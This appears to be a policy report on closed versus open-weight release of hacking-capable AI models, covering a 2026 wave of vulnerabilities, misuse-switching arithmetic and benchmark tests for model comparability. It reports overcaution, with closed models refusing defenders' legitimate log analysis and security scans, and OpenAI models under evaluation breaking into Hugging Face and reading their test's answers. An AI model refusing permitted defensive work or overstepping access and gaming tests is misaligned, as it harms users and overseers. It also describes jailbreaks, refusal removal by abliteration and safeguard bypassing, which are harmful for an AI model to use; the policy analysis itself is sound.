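In October 2026 so many serious flaws became public that security workers called the month "Black October". The table follows Hacktron's *PHP2Shell & October’s critical CVEs, two weeks on*, except the last row, which comes from Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026).

| Flaw | Fix released | Known attacks |
|---|---|---|
| PHP2Shell, in the web language PHP | 21 October | Attempts from 17 October; 24 firewalls taken over |
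| Brotli, a decoder used by web servers | 21 October | On the US government's list of exploited flaws; one recorded attempt failed in 50 replays |
| Plex, a home media server | Early August | From 17 October; attackers installed software to mine cryptocurrency |
| GitLab, which stores source code | 12 October | Attempts, including one on the Alpine Linux project |
| GitLab, a second flaw | 21 October | None reported |
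| Linux, in its networking code | Mid-October | Suspicious scanning, but no mass attack |

AI clearly contributed to the wave, but the models that researchers have named are closed ones used by defenders. Sundararajan writes in *Black October* that the firm Calif found PHP2Shell with OpenAI's models, and that Google's security company Wiz found it with its own models. An Anthropic employee reported the Linux flaw, and Anthropic says Claude wrote a working attack to demonstrate it.

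Nobody has publicly traced any of these attacks to an open-weight model. The closest case is the takeover of the 24 Palo Alto Networks firewalls. The security firm Dream Research found signs of AI-assisted tools on the attackers' servers, but it had no direct evidence that AI wrote the exploit. Such signs also don't show whether a model was open or closed. When Hacktron tested how well models could adapt the PHP2Shell exploit to new targets, the leading closed models did it within hours, while the open models it tried failed.

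This doesn't rule out the use of open models, because someone who runs GLM-5.3 on a private machine leaves investigators no request logs, only the finished exploit. Human attackers also had help from details of PHP2Shell that leaked before the patch was ready. Amazon recorded an attempt to use the flaw four days before the PHP Foundation announced it.

The flaws found in October are better evidence of how much the preparation had left undone. Around 70% of websites reportedly run PHP, and researchers had suspected since 2004 that attacks of this kind were possible, yet the flaws were still there six months after Glasswing began. In mid-October OpenAI ran an unreleased model on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Hackaday reports that the model produced 948 working exploits for about $1,279 each. Every exploit could give an ordinary user account full control of the machine.

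Installing the fixes was also slow. The number of exposed machines vulnerable to PHP2Shell fell by about 67% in the first week, but nearly half of the affected organisations still had at least one. The Dutch government's cybersecurity centre was tracking 757 products that might contain the flaw and had confirmed fixes for 144. Plex users had more than two months to update before the attacks began, well over the 45 days allowed in the calculation above. People easily forget about PHP inside a firewall or Plex on a home computer.

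### Was the delay needed?

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos #2*, thought restricting the model was necessary and every alternative "vastly worse". The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, asked policymakers in *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* to treat the growth in hacking ability as a national security risk needing urgent action. Anthropic admitted in May that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model. On this view, an open release in April would have given everyone a model that could write exploits while Mozilla still had 271 flaws to fix.

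Nathan Lambert, who builds open models and whose estimates of the lag appear above, disagreed in early autumn. He wrote that if Mythos had accidentally come out with open weights in April, the world would have been more or less "fine". He argued that GLM-5.3 had crossed the same threshold, and that more than a month after its release there was little public sign that much had changed. He expected an open Mythos to cause more incidents, but thought they would speed up an existing trend rather than bring a new kind of danger. He presented this as a test of people who had predicted disaster.

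Some security specialists were also sceptical of the alarm. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, had helped organise a letter describing Mythos-class models as quite good but not uniquely good at finding and weaponising flaws, though he thought Mythos was probably the best model for finding bugs and especially strong at writing exploits (Hendrix, 2026, *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos Export Ban*). In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, the podcaster Rob Wiblin had said that the model would be an actual disaster in criminal hands, but he later put himself at "50/50" on whether its powers had been exaggerated.

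After the October disclosures, Lambert revisited his claim in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (30 October 2026). He largely stands by it but says he is nervous about it and isn't a security expert. He expects an expensive and laborious change in how the whole industry maintains software, and he is no longer sure that "fine" is the right word for that. He also gives more credit to the safety researchers who had warned of a new period of instability without predicting catastrophe. The Firefox experiment didn't change his mind, because an attacker who has the exploit must still plant a web page and get people to visit it.

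Even with that qualification, his argument has a gap. He uses the quiet weeks after GLM-5.3's release to judge what would have happened in April, but GLM-5.3 came out after 143 days of repairs. If those repairs worked, September would have been quiet even if an open release in April would have been dangerous. A month is also a short time for attackers to build operations and for investigators to find them.

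Those who argue that the delay protects people can't point to a disaster it prevented. GPT-5.5 was nearly as strong as an early version of Mythos Preview, and no catastrophe followed when it went on sale in April, although it had filters that an open model would lack. The damage confirmed in October was serious for the victims but far from a collapse of the internet.

Researchers could test this more directly by running GLM-5.3 with the same budget against widely used software as it stood on 7 April and on 28 August, giving it only what was public on each date. The delay protected people if the model broke into many more of the April versions, and gave little protection if it did about equally well on both. The model may have learned about some of the repairs in training, which would make the April software look weaker than it was, so researchers would have to check its successful attacks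 for signs of this.

Until somebody does this, it is reasonable to think that the delay helped protect the software that partners repaired and had little effect on the rest of the internet. Firefox users were safer because Mozilla got the model first, but PHP users gained much less because PHP's worst flaws remained unfixed throughout the period. A regulator can credit a closed release for the repairs partners made without deciding whether an open Mythos would have been a catastrophe, but it would need to know who got access, when, and what they fixed.

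### Harms that months can and cannot reduce

Software suits this kind of preparation because one team can write a fix and copy it to every machine that accepts updates, at almost no cost. Some defences also work against flaws that nobody has found yet. Anthropic and AISI both recommend tighter access controls, safer default settings and thorough logging. An organisation can do much of this in weeks, without access to any advanced model.

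Biological risk is different because no one can patch the human immune system like software. Toner, who stresses that she isn't an expert in the field, lists some measures that could still make use of the time before an open equivalent arrives. Companies that make DNA to order could screen their customers and the sequences they request, so that a person with a model's instructions would still struggle to get the materials. Governments could stockpile protective equipment and monitor disease outbreaks more widely. She also suggests research towards a universal flu vaccine and antiviral drugs that work against many viruses.

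These measures need very different amounts of time. Screening depends on a limited number of companies, and a government that had the rules ready might get much of it working within months. Vaccine research can take years and still fail. Suppose a programme would take five years and the lag is six months. Then

U = 6 − 0 − 60 = −54 months

and even a lag of ten months would leave the programme more than four years late. Closed release can't supply that time. The work has to begin when researchers first forecast the capability, which is why Toner wanted it to start in 2025. Partial progress helps with some measures, since half a stockpile still protects some hospitals, but half-finished research on a vaccine protects nobody.

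Delaying open access to a dangerous biological capability can still be worthwhile, even if nobody uses the time to prepare. If open access would raise the risk of an attack every month, a six-month delay avoids six months of that added risk. But afterwards the danger is the same as it would have been without the delay. For biological harms, a regulator should therefore credit closed release mainly with postponing the danger, and count preparation as a benefit only when a government or company has a defence it can finish within the lag.

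## Working out what closed release still protects afterwards

Once an equivalent open-weight model is released, a closed developer's filters and bans still work, but the people they stop can download that model and continue. The protection that closed release still offers depends on how many of those people switch and how many of them succeed.

### Marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defines marginal risk as how much open models increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond closed models or older technologies such as web search. By this definition, an open model that offers biological information already on Wikipedia adds very little risk, even if its answers look alarming on their own.

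Kapoor and colleagues' method has six steps. The analyst names a threat and the people likely to carry it out, describes the risk that exists without open models, and lists the defences already in place. The analyst then gives the evidence that open models add to the risk, estimates how easily people could defend against the added risk, and states what is uncertain. Kapoor and colleagues found that six of seven earlier studies of misuse had left some of this out.

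They also tried the method on two threats. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, since attackers already had tools for this. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, which fine-tuned open models had made much easier to produce. The judgement on software flaws dates from early 2024, when they knew of no attacker who had successfully used an open model in this way, and it is too old to rely on now that GLM-5.3 can build attacks on browsers.

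How much protection closed release still gives depends on the baseline the analyst compares the model with. Kapoor and colleagues allow several baselines, including release through an API, and warn against assuming that closed release is inherently safer, because API safeguards can fail. Once an equally capable open model is free to download, the baseline has to include it. Controls on the closed model then prevent only misuse by people who don't switch to the open one.

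Developers of open models already reason this way. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) supports its assessment of one such model's chemical risk partly by citing the "wide existing availability of comparable capability". This is reasonable for a single release, but it can hide a large combined risk. If five equal open models are available, withdrawing any one changes almost nothing, so each has almost no marginal risk, although the five together may have added a lot. A closed developer could also use this argument to claim that its duties should be lighter because an open equivalent has made its own model less important.

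### Counting the attempts that move

Take an invented example. In one year people make 1,000 attempts to misuse a closed model, all of which would succeed without controls. The developer's controls stop 800. An equal open model is available, and 70% of the people blocked switch to it and succeed. That accounts for 560 attempts, so the controls still prevent 240. In general,

prevented = A × b × (1 − s)

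where A is the number of attempts, b is the share the controls stop, and s is the share of those blocked who switch and succeed.

| Share who switch and succeed | Attempts still prevented |
|---|---|
| 0% | 800 |
| 30% | 560 |
| 50% | 400 |
| 70% | 240 |
| 90% | 80 |
| 100% | 0 |

When most people switch, a small error in s changes the result a lot. The controls prevent 80 attempts if s is 90%, but only 40 if it is 95%. This share is the proportion of people who try an open model multiplied by the proportion of those who succeed with it, so 70% could mean that everyone tries and 70% succeed, or that 70% try and all of them succeed.

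The same numbers can be used to test the closed developer's argument for lighter duties. Suppose the closed model did not exist and 70% of all 1,000 attempts succeeded with the open one. Selling the closed model without controls would raise the number of successes from 700 to 1,000. With controls, the total is 760, made up of 200 attempts that succeed on the closed model and 560 that succeed after moving to the open one. The controls therefore cut the misuse that the closed model adds from 300 successful attempts to 60. The developer can fairly claim that its model adds less risk than it used to, but the controls still prevent four-fifths of the misuse it would otherwise add.

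Counting attempts overstates the controls' benefit if the most dangerous people are the most likely to switch. If the 560 who switch each do $100,000 of damage, and the 240 who give up would each have done $10,000, the controls prevent 30% of the blocked attempts but only 4% of the damage. There is reason to expect something like this, because well-funded attackers find substitutes soonest in Commey's model.

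Some of the 240 might also regain access to a closed model by opening a new account or trying a developer with weaker filters. The calculation leaves this out, so it gives an upper limit on what the controls prevent.

### What makes people switch

Cost used to discourage switching. In January and February 2026, criminals on forums monitored by the security company Check Point estimated that a private, unrestricted model would cost $5,000 to $50,000 and take three to 12 months to train, according to Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026).

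Someone who rents a model from a hosting company can avoid most of this. The programmer Simon Willison found nine hosts offering GLM-5.2, almost all at $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens. GPT-5.5 cost $5 and $30, and recent Claude Opus models cost $5 and $25. At those prices, a job with ten million input tokens and one million output tokens would cost about $18 on GLM-5.2, $75 on Opus and $80 on GPT-5.5. The models may need different numbers of tokens for the same job, but price is now more likely to be a reason to switch than an obstacle to switching.

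Criminals often turn to open models for privacy, but renting reduces that privacy because the host knows which model a customer is running. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that developers could arrange some monitoring with hosts. Anyone who wants to avoid this monitoring still has to find their own hardware.

Reliability has been a bigger obstacle. Check Point Research reports that one seller of hacking tools told a forum that running models locally was "more of a burden than something productive". RAPTOR is an open-source tool that uses AI to find and exploit flaws. Leading commercial models consistently gave its developers code that compiled, at about $0.03 per flaw, but code from locally run models was often broken. But this evidence predates GLM-5.2, and some of the forum users were running far smaller models.

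Switching also requires skill. For *Dark AI*, the security company BI.ZONE tested the most popular uncensored models and found that none could produce a ready-to-use attack tool. The best scripts were well organised but had broken parts. An experienced attacker could save some time by repairing them, but a novice would be stuck. If novices make up most of the people a closed developer blocks, many of those who try an open model will fail with it.

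Habit may also preserve some of the protection that closed release provides. Transmit Security, another security company, cites a CrowdStrike finding that criminal forums mentioned ChatGPT 550% more often than any other model. Mentions are a poor measure of use, since people also talk about well-known products they don't use. But a familiar website that needs no installation is an obvious place to start, and someone who only half intended to commit a crime may not look any further after a refusal.

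### What attackers have chosen

Many capable attackers have kept using closed models. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes a report by OALABS Research on one hacker who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. Check Point Research traced VoidLink, an advanced set of tools for attacking Linux machines, to one developer who had used the paid version of a ByteDance coding assistant. The developer produced over 88,000 lines of code in under a week, though the project's plan had allotted three teams 30 weeks for the work.

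People also pay to regain access to closed models. Sophos found sellers on criminal forums offering access keys for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, and Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes attackers who register accounts automatically and keep replacing them. A criminal service called Xanthorox claimed to have its own independent model, but Google found that it relied on commercial APIs and bypassed their safeguards. If open models were already a good replacement, attackers would have less reason to go to this trouble.

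These cases probably overstate the use of closed models, because their developers keep logs and publish what they find. Nobody has a comparable record of what people do on their own machines. Other security companies describe a market where open models are common. BI.ZONE says 70% of the malicious AI tools it studied were fine-tuned open models, available free or for $6 to $990 a month. Flashpoint reports that by the first half of 2026 criminals could run customised models on their own equipment, and ThreatDown (2026) found a thriving trade both in access to closed models and in open models with the safeguards removed.

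All these companies sell protection against the threats they describe. BI.ZONE's figure counts tools rather than users, and one popular closed model might have more criminal users than dozens of obscure open ones. More importantly, none of these reports tracks what people do after a closed developer blocks them. The share who switch to open models was probably low at the start of 2026, when open models were unreliable and hard to run. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 have presumably raised it, but nobody knows by how much.

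Researchers could measure part of it with human uplift trials, which *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes. These trials compare people who have access to a model with a control group who don't. A trial could give one group a closed model with its controls on, a second group an open model, and a third group neither. The results would show how often people succeed after switching. It is harder to find out how many people switch, because a developer can see a banned customer open another account but not download an open model.

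### How much the controls stop

The example assumed that controls stop 80% of attempts, but the real figure varies between developers and types of attacker. The non-profit SaferAI compared GLM-5.2 with Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking tasks and on biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses. The Next Web reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks. Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark on it.

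The difference between Opus and GLM-5.2 is greatest for people who make little effort to disguise what they want. If Opus refuses their request, they can get an answer from GLM-5.2, and then only their own lack of skill or the limits of the model's abilities would stop them. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refuses some openly malicious requests, but anyone who hosts the model can get around its safeguards.

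SaferAI's result is less informative about determined attackers. Another non-profit, Far.ai, found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in the closed models Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A universal jailbreak is a phrasing that gets past a model's safeguards on many kinds of request. Developers can fix a jailbreak once they know of it, but until then the safeguards may stop very little.

If controls stop only 30% of the 1,000 attempts, and 70% of those blocked switch to an open model and succeed, closed release prevents 90 attempts instead of 240. A regulator that applies lighter rules to closed release should therefore test each developer's controls, preferably with people trying hard to beat them.

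### What monitoring still reveals

A developer can learn from misuse it fails to prevent. Google Threat Intelligence Group saw APT45, a hacking group linked to North Korea, send thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and check working exploits. It also saw APT27, a group linked to China, use Gemini to speed up work on software that probably manages a network for hiding where attacks come from. Google can disable accounts used this way, and publishing the attackers' methods helps organisations that have never used Gemini.

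Anthropic compared 13,873 observations of malicious activity with MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques. Every observation fitted a category, but the catalogue had no entry for the behaviour that distinguished the most dangerous attackers, such as letting an AI agent run a whole attack and change its plan during it. Defenders who use the catalogue to decide what to look for would miss this behaviour. The calculation counts prevented attempts, so it doesn't include the benefit of discovering such behaviour.

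The benefit of monitoring will shrink as attackers move to models that nobody monitors, and the most capable attackers may well go first. Banning attackers also becomes a harder choice for the developer. Before an open equivalent exists, a banned attacker will often return under another name, and the developer can watch them again. Once one exists, a ban may send the attacker to a private machine for good. Leaving dangerous customers active just to study them would be reckless, but a developer should at least record what they did and share it before closing the account.

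Investigators have other sources too. Google's researchers found an exploit that criminals had planned to use on a large scale against a previously unknown flaw. They are confident that AI helped make it, partly because the code contained an invented severity score, though they don't think the model was Gemini. The hacker who broke into 14 companies left his working files on a machine he had compromised. Such finds depend on luck or a mistake by the attacker, whereas the developer of a closed model can check its logs every day.

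### Where the closed model is still better

An open model can match a closed one on many tasks and still fail at the hardest. Kimi K3, for instance, finished AISI's simulated network attack far less often than the best closed models. According to Lawfare, criminals also can't simply ask an open-weight model to run a whole attack campaign, although such models do speed up experts' work.

Switching to the open model then fails more often for the attacks that need the most capability. Suppose 100 of the 800 blocked attempts are hard in this sense, and only 10% of them succeed on the open model, while 70% of the other 700 do. The controls now prevent 90 hard attempts and 210 others, for a total of 300 instead of 240. If the hard attempts would also do the most damage, the closed developer's controls still prevent a larger share of the damage than of the attempts. This works against the effect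 of skilled attackers switching more quickly, and a regulator would need to know which effect is larger for the harm in question.

### Defenders can switch too

Filters also block people who are trying to stop an attack. In July 2026, attackers broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for download, using AI agents to carry out the whole attack. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the agents uploaded a malicious dataset, which used two weaknesses in the company's processing software to run commands on one of its machines. The agents then collected passwords and other credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend.

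Hugging Face's own AI-assisted monitoring raised the alarm. The security team first tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the attackers' actions with closed models, through their APIs. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies these models as Claude Opus and Fable. The models' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. Running the model in-house also meant that the analysis didn't send the stolen credentials in the log to another company.

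*Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* describes another such case, in which Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both refused a software team's request for a security scan of its own product. Kapoor and colleagues had foreseen this difficulty in 2024, noting that searching for flaws isn't misuse in itself, so a developer has to guess who is asking and why.

Strict filters on a closed model can block defenders as well as attackers. Once an equivalent open model is available, both can switch to it, so the filters prevent less misuse but also hinder defence less. Not all defenders can switch as easily, though. Hugging Face had the servers and staff to run GLM-5.2 at short notice, but a hospital may not. Hugging Face advises other organisations to choose and check a model they can run themselves before they need one.

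Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that systems that stop one attack can go on to stop millions more. The Next Web reports that Henry Papadatos of SaferAI considers this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital can't. He also thinks the industry should not publish dangerous capabilities at all. The incident is good evidence that filters can delay an emergency response. It is much weaker evidence that open models help defenders more than attackers overall, and Hugging Face itself says the incident is not an argument against safeguards on closed models.

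### Duties that do not depend on release

When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, it didn't know which model the agents had used, but thought it might have been a jailbroken closed model or an open one without restrictions. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible. *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026) identifies them as GPT-5.6 Sol and another that OpenAI called "even more capable".

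The models had broken in during an evaluation by OpenAI, and they used their access to read the answers to ExploitGym, the test they were taking. No customer had asked for this, so OpenAI could not have prevented it by banning every malicious user of its API. It also would have made no difference if an equally capable open model had been available.

A regulator should therefore consider each duty separately before deciding what an open equivalent changes.

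| Duty | Harm it addresses | Effect of an open equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering and monitoring customers' requests | Misuse through the API | Prevents less as attackers switch |
| Protecting the weights of the matched model | Theft of that model | Matters much less, because a thief can download an equal one |
| Securing the developer's other systems | Theft of newer models and customers' data | None |
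| Reporting serious incidents | Victims and regulators finding out too late | None |
| Overseeing the developer's own use of its models | Attacks and accidents caused by its own agents | None |

A company's duty to secure its models still matters after an open model matches one of them, because the same systems usually hold stronger models that no open developer has matched yet. Guarding the old weights against theft achieves little by then, but relaxing security because of them would expose the newer models.

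Reporting an incident quickly helps the victim, whatever kind of model caused the harm. Hugging Face had to contain the attack and disclose it publicly without knowing which model was behind it. METR's (2025) model safety framework, written for developers who follow the European Union's code of practice, has a separate section on readiness for serious incidents.

Oversight of internal use means controlling what a model under test can reach, watching what it does and being able to stop it. Outsiders can check some of this afterwards. OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike to help establish what its models had done on both companies' networks, and asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to assess the models' behaviour. Keeping weights private doesn't make such tests safer, so closed release is no reason to lighten this duty, even before an equivalent open-weight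 model exists.

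## Deciding when an open model is comparable

Z.ai's own figures for GLM-5.3 can support either answer to the question of whether it matches Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's restricted model of June 2026. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, gives its model 84.5% on CyberGym, slightly above the Anthropic model's 83.8%. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 is far behind, with 54.4% to 78.0%. A regulator who chose the benchmark after seeing these scores could defend whichever conclusion they preferred, so they should fix the test in advance:

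1. Name the capability that justified the designation.
2. Choose tasks that neither developer has seen.
3. Give both models the same tools and budget.
4. Let the testers fine-tune the open model, since its users can.
5. Set the margin within which the open model counts as comparable.
6. Run every task several times.
7. Have an independent body run the test and judge the result.

### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

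Naming the capability being compared settles much of the disagreement about GLM-5.3. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes the ability that worried Anthropic most in Mythos Preview, which was turning flaws into small footholds and combining them into a complete attack. One such foothold is the power to overwrite part of a program's memory. If a designation rests on that ability, an open model that only finds flaws isn't comparable.

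Several claims that open models have caught up are about finding software flaws. AISLE took the code in which Mythos Preview had found its showcased flaws and gave the relevant pieces to other models, many of them small and open. According to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*, AISLE tested eight models on a memory flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, and all eight recognised it, including one that cost $0.11 per million tokens. Results were mixed on a subtler flaw in OpenBSD, another operating system.

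AISLE had already done a hard part of the search by choosing the right piece of code. Most of the models also failed to detect when the flaw was gone. When AISLE showed them the repaired FreeBSD code, three of them reported a flaw in every run and gave false reasons for it. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, ten of them flawed, and a model flags all ten along with 30% of the others. The model raises 2,997 false alarms, so only about one warning in 300 is real.

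Semgrep's narrow win for GLM-5.2 over Claude Code is also about detection. SC Media explains that the test covered one class of flaw, in which a web application fails to check whether a user is allowed to open the record they ask for. GLM-5.2 found flaws at about $0.17 each, but Semgrep ran the test only once, on a single dataset. The score it used, called F1, is

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where P is the share of the model's warnings that are real and R is the share of real flaws it finds. A model that finds half the flaws and is right in a third of its warnings scores 40%. The formula gives no credit for using a flaw.

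For this class of flaw, that may not matter much, because an attacker can sometimes exploit one by changing a number in a web address. Memory flaws are usually much harder to exploit. The FreeBSD attack needed more than 1,000 bytes of code but had room for only about 304, so Mythos Preview split the code across 15 network requests. The models AISLE tested suggested other methods, but AISLE left open whether Mythos was better at building a usable exploit. Before GLM-5.3 came out, Semgrep's own technology chief, Drew Dennison, told SC Media that no open model was close to Mythos at this.

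The regulator should also specify which result counts as success. ExploitBench gives credit for partial progress, so Kimi K3 could score points without building a complete exploit. If the regulator is worried about complete attacks, the testers should count those instead of points.

### Tasks, tools and fine-tuning

GLM-5.3 often draws on code it remembers from training, even when told not to. Help Net Security reports that Irregular banned remembered code in one set of tests, but the model repeatedly reproduced it and used it to reach correct answers. Cutting off internet access doesn't prevent this either. Testers therefore have to write new software or use flaws discovered after both the open and closed models were trained.

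Testing on unseen tasks can change how an open model compares with closed ones. Z.ai rated GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on its own private software benchmark. Since a closed model's developer could see the tasks during a test, testers should use each set only once or get a binding promise that the developer won't keep the tasks.

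Semgrep's best result came from GPT-5.5 in the company's own system, which finds the parts of an application open to attack and directs the model to them, while GLM-5.2 had only a plain prompt. Giving both models the same tools can still favour one of them, so a fairer test would try the same few set-ups with both models on practice tasks, then use each model's best set-up in the real test.

An equal budget could mean equal time, equal tokens or equal money. Z.ai used time for ExploitGym, a set of 869 exploit-building tasks, and assumed a speed of 115 tokens per second for GLM-5.3 and 40 for Kimi K3. At those speeds, a two-hour limit would allow GLM-5.3 up to 828,000 tokens and Kimi K3 up to 288,000. Money is probably closest to what limits an attacker, and an equal amount buys more attempts with a cheaper model. Dennison points out that ten runs of a cheap model can beat one run of an expensive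 one.

The testers should also try more than one time limit. When the limit on ExploitGym rose from two hours to six, GLM-5.3 solved 130 tasks instead of 105, and the Anthropic model solved 247 instead of 181. The gap grew from 76 tasks to 117, so testing only with the two-hour limit would have made the models look more alike.

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with its refusals in place, but anyone who downloads a model can remove them. Kumari reports that Anthropic weakened GLM-5.3's refusals by "abliteration", which suppresses the internal pattern behind them, and that the altered model could still do most normal tasks. Further training can also make a model more capable. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and attributes all of the improvement to later training, including a rise in the ExploitBench score from 24.4% to 54.4%.

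Few attackers could afford training on that scale. The testers should choose a fine-tuning budget that suits the attackers they are worried about, and train the model on different tasks from those in the test. They should also turn off the closed model's outer filters, as CAISI did. Otherwise an open model could seem equal only because the filters blocked the closed one's answers. An open model that fails the test may pass some months later, after its users have improved it, so a failure shouldn't be treated as final.

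### Setting a margin

An ordinary statistical test checks for a difference between two models, but with few tasks it can easily miss a large one. Suppose a closed model solves 42 of 70 tasks and an open one solves 33. The gap is 13 points, but the 95% interval runs from the open model being 29 points worse to it being four points better. Since the interval includes zero, the difference isn't statistically significant, and a regulator could mistake this for proof that the models are equal.

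A non-inferiority test checks whether the open model is worse than the closed one by no more than a set margin. Medical researchers use it to see whether a cheaper or gentler drug works nearly as well as the standard one. The testers subtract the closed model's success rate from the open model's and calculate a 95% interval for the difference. With a margin of 5 percentage points, the open model passes only if the whole interval lies above −5.

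AISI used 70 short hacking tasks in its comparison of open and closed models. Suppose two models each solve 60% of such a set. If all the results are independent, the interval on the difference is

±1.96 × √(2 × 0.6 × 0.4 / 70) = ±0.16

or 16 points either way. The open model could still be 16 points worse, so it fails even though the scores are identical. To pass, it would have to score about 11 points higher than the closed model, and a truly equal model would be that lucky only about 9% of the time. The testers would need 738 tasks to narrow the interval to 5 points, and about 1,500 for an equal model to pass four times out of five.

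A wider margin makes the test easier to pass, but it can defeat the purpose of the designation. In CAISI's tests, Mythos Preview scored 57% on ExploitBench and GPT-5.5 scored 41%. Suppose a regulator designated Mythos Preview because it was much stronger than GPT-5.5. With a 20-point margin, GPT-5.5 would count as comparable. A margin of 8 points, half the gap between their scores, would avoid this.

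Margins in percentage points also work badly when both models usually fail. If the closed model succeeds in 14% of its attempts, an open model that succeeds in only 4% would count as comparable under a 10-point margin. A ratio works better in that case, such as requiring the open model to reach at least three-quarters of the closed model's success rate.

### Using the same tasks and repeating them

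The 16-point interval assumes that one model's result on a task is unrelated to the other's. In practice, hard tasks tend to defeat both models, so giving both the same tasks removes some of the uncertainty. When the overall scores are equal, the interval becomes

±1.96 × √(q / n)

where n is the number of tasks and q is the share that only one of the models solved. With unrelated results and a 60% success rate, q would be 48%, which gives 16 points again. If the models disagree on only 24% of the tasks, the interval shrinks to 11 points.

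Part of that disagreement is luck, because a model can solve a task on one attempt and fail on the next. Repeating each task k times averages out the luck:

±1.96 × √((v + w / k) / n)

Here v is the part of q that comes from real differences between the models on particular tasks, and w is the part that comes from luck. The last three rows of the table assume that v is 0.04 and w is 0.20. A v of 0.04 means that the two models' true success rates on a task typically differ by about 20 percentage points, and which model is ahead varies from task to task.

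| Test with 70 tasks | 95% interval on the difference |
|---|---|
| Unrelated results, one run | ±16 points |
| Same tasks, one run | ±11 points |
| Same tasks, five runs each | ±7 points |
| Same tasks, unlimited runs | ±5 points |

Even with unlimited runs, the interval would be nearly 5 points, because the 70 tasks are only a sample of the attacks the regulator cares about. A different 70 might suit the open model better or worse. Adding tasks reduces this uncertainty, but only if they are varied. All 41 flaws in ExploitBench are in Chrome's JavaScript engine, so one gap in a model's knowledge could affect its results on many of them.

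### GLM-5.3 against the two Mythos models

It isn't entirely clear which Anthropic model Z.ai used for comparison. The model card labels the column "Fable 5 (w/ fallback)", but Baptista and Chen, who covered the launch for Reuters, attribute the 83.8% score on CyberGym to Mythos 5. Fable 5 is the version on general sale, with strict limits on hacking. The fallback was probably another model that answered when those limits blocked a request. If so, an unrestricted Mythos 5 might have scored higher.

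| Test | GLM-5.3 | Anthropic model | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 84.5% | 83.8% (Fable 5 or Mythos 5) | Z.ai for GLM-5.3 |
| ExploitBench, with partial credit | 54.4% | 78.0% (Fable 5 or Mythos 5) | Z.ai for GLM-5.3 |
| ExploitGym, six hours | 130 of 869 | 247 of 869 (Fable 5 or Mythos 5) | Z.ai for GLM-5.3 |
| ExploitBench, complete exploits | 50 of 410 | 56 of 410 (Mythos Preview) | Anthropic |

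On CyberGym, GLM-5.3 would easily pass a test with a 5-point margin. The benchmark has 1,507 tasks, so the difference of 0.7 points is uncertain by only about 2.6 points. But CyberGym tests only detection, and it now barely separates the leading models. GLM-5.2 was within 7 points of the Anthropic model on CyberGym but 54 points behind on ExploitBench. Epoch AI describes the same problem in April, when benchmarks near their maximum score did not show how much better Mythos Preview was than GPT-5.5 at building exploits.

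GLM-5.3 clearly falls short of Mythos 5 on the exploit tests. It trails by 24 points on ExploitBench, though that benchmark has so few tasks that the gap could be off by as much as 20 points in either direction. On ExploitGym, which is more precise, it trails by 13 points, give or take about four. A regulator who had designated Mythos 5 for its ability to build exploits should conclude that GLM-5.3 isn't comparable.

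When Lambert wrote that GLM-5.3 had crossed the Mythos threshold, he meant Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic announced in April. His view has some support. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, close to the 57% CAISI measured for Mythos Preview, though the set-ups differed. The two models were also close in Anthropic's count of complete exploits.

Even that result doesn't quite establish a match. If the attempts were independent, GLM-5.3's true success rate could be up to 6 points lower than Mythos Preview's, or as little as 63% of it. GLM-5.3 would then narrowly fail a test that allowed a 5-point gap, and would also fail one that required three-quarters of the closed model's rate. The calculation is rough because both models probably made ten attempts at each of the same 41 flaws, and repeated attempts at the same flaw aren't independent.

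Epoch AI's cyber index puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind, but it combines many hacking skills, so its result can reasonably differ from that of a test of exploits alone. The Straits Times reports that GLM-5.3 also still trails the leading American models at long attacks in Irregular's tests. GLM-5.3 may well be comparable to Mythos Preview for a designation based on building exploits, but it probably isn't for one based on attacking whole networks.

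Most of these figures come from companies with a stake in the answer. Z.ai gains customers if its model looks equal to Anthropic's. Anthropic had a reason to stress GLM-5.3's strength when it was warning about open weights, but would have a reason to play down that strength if a match could make Anthropic lose a reduced designation. Outsiders also can't check much of the evidence. According to noze's *GLM-5.3*, a post on a company blog, Z.ai's public register listed 2,436 flaws on 18 August, of which only 53 had been disclosed.

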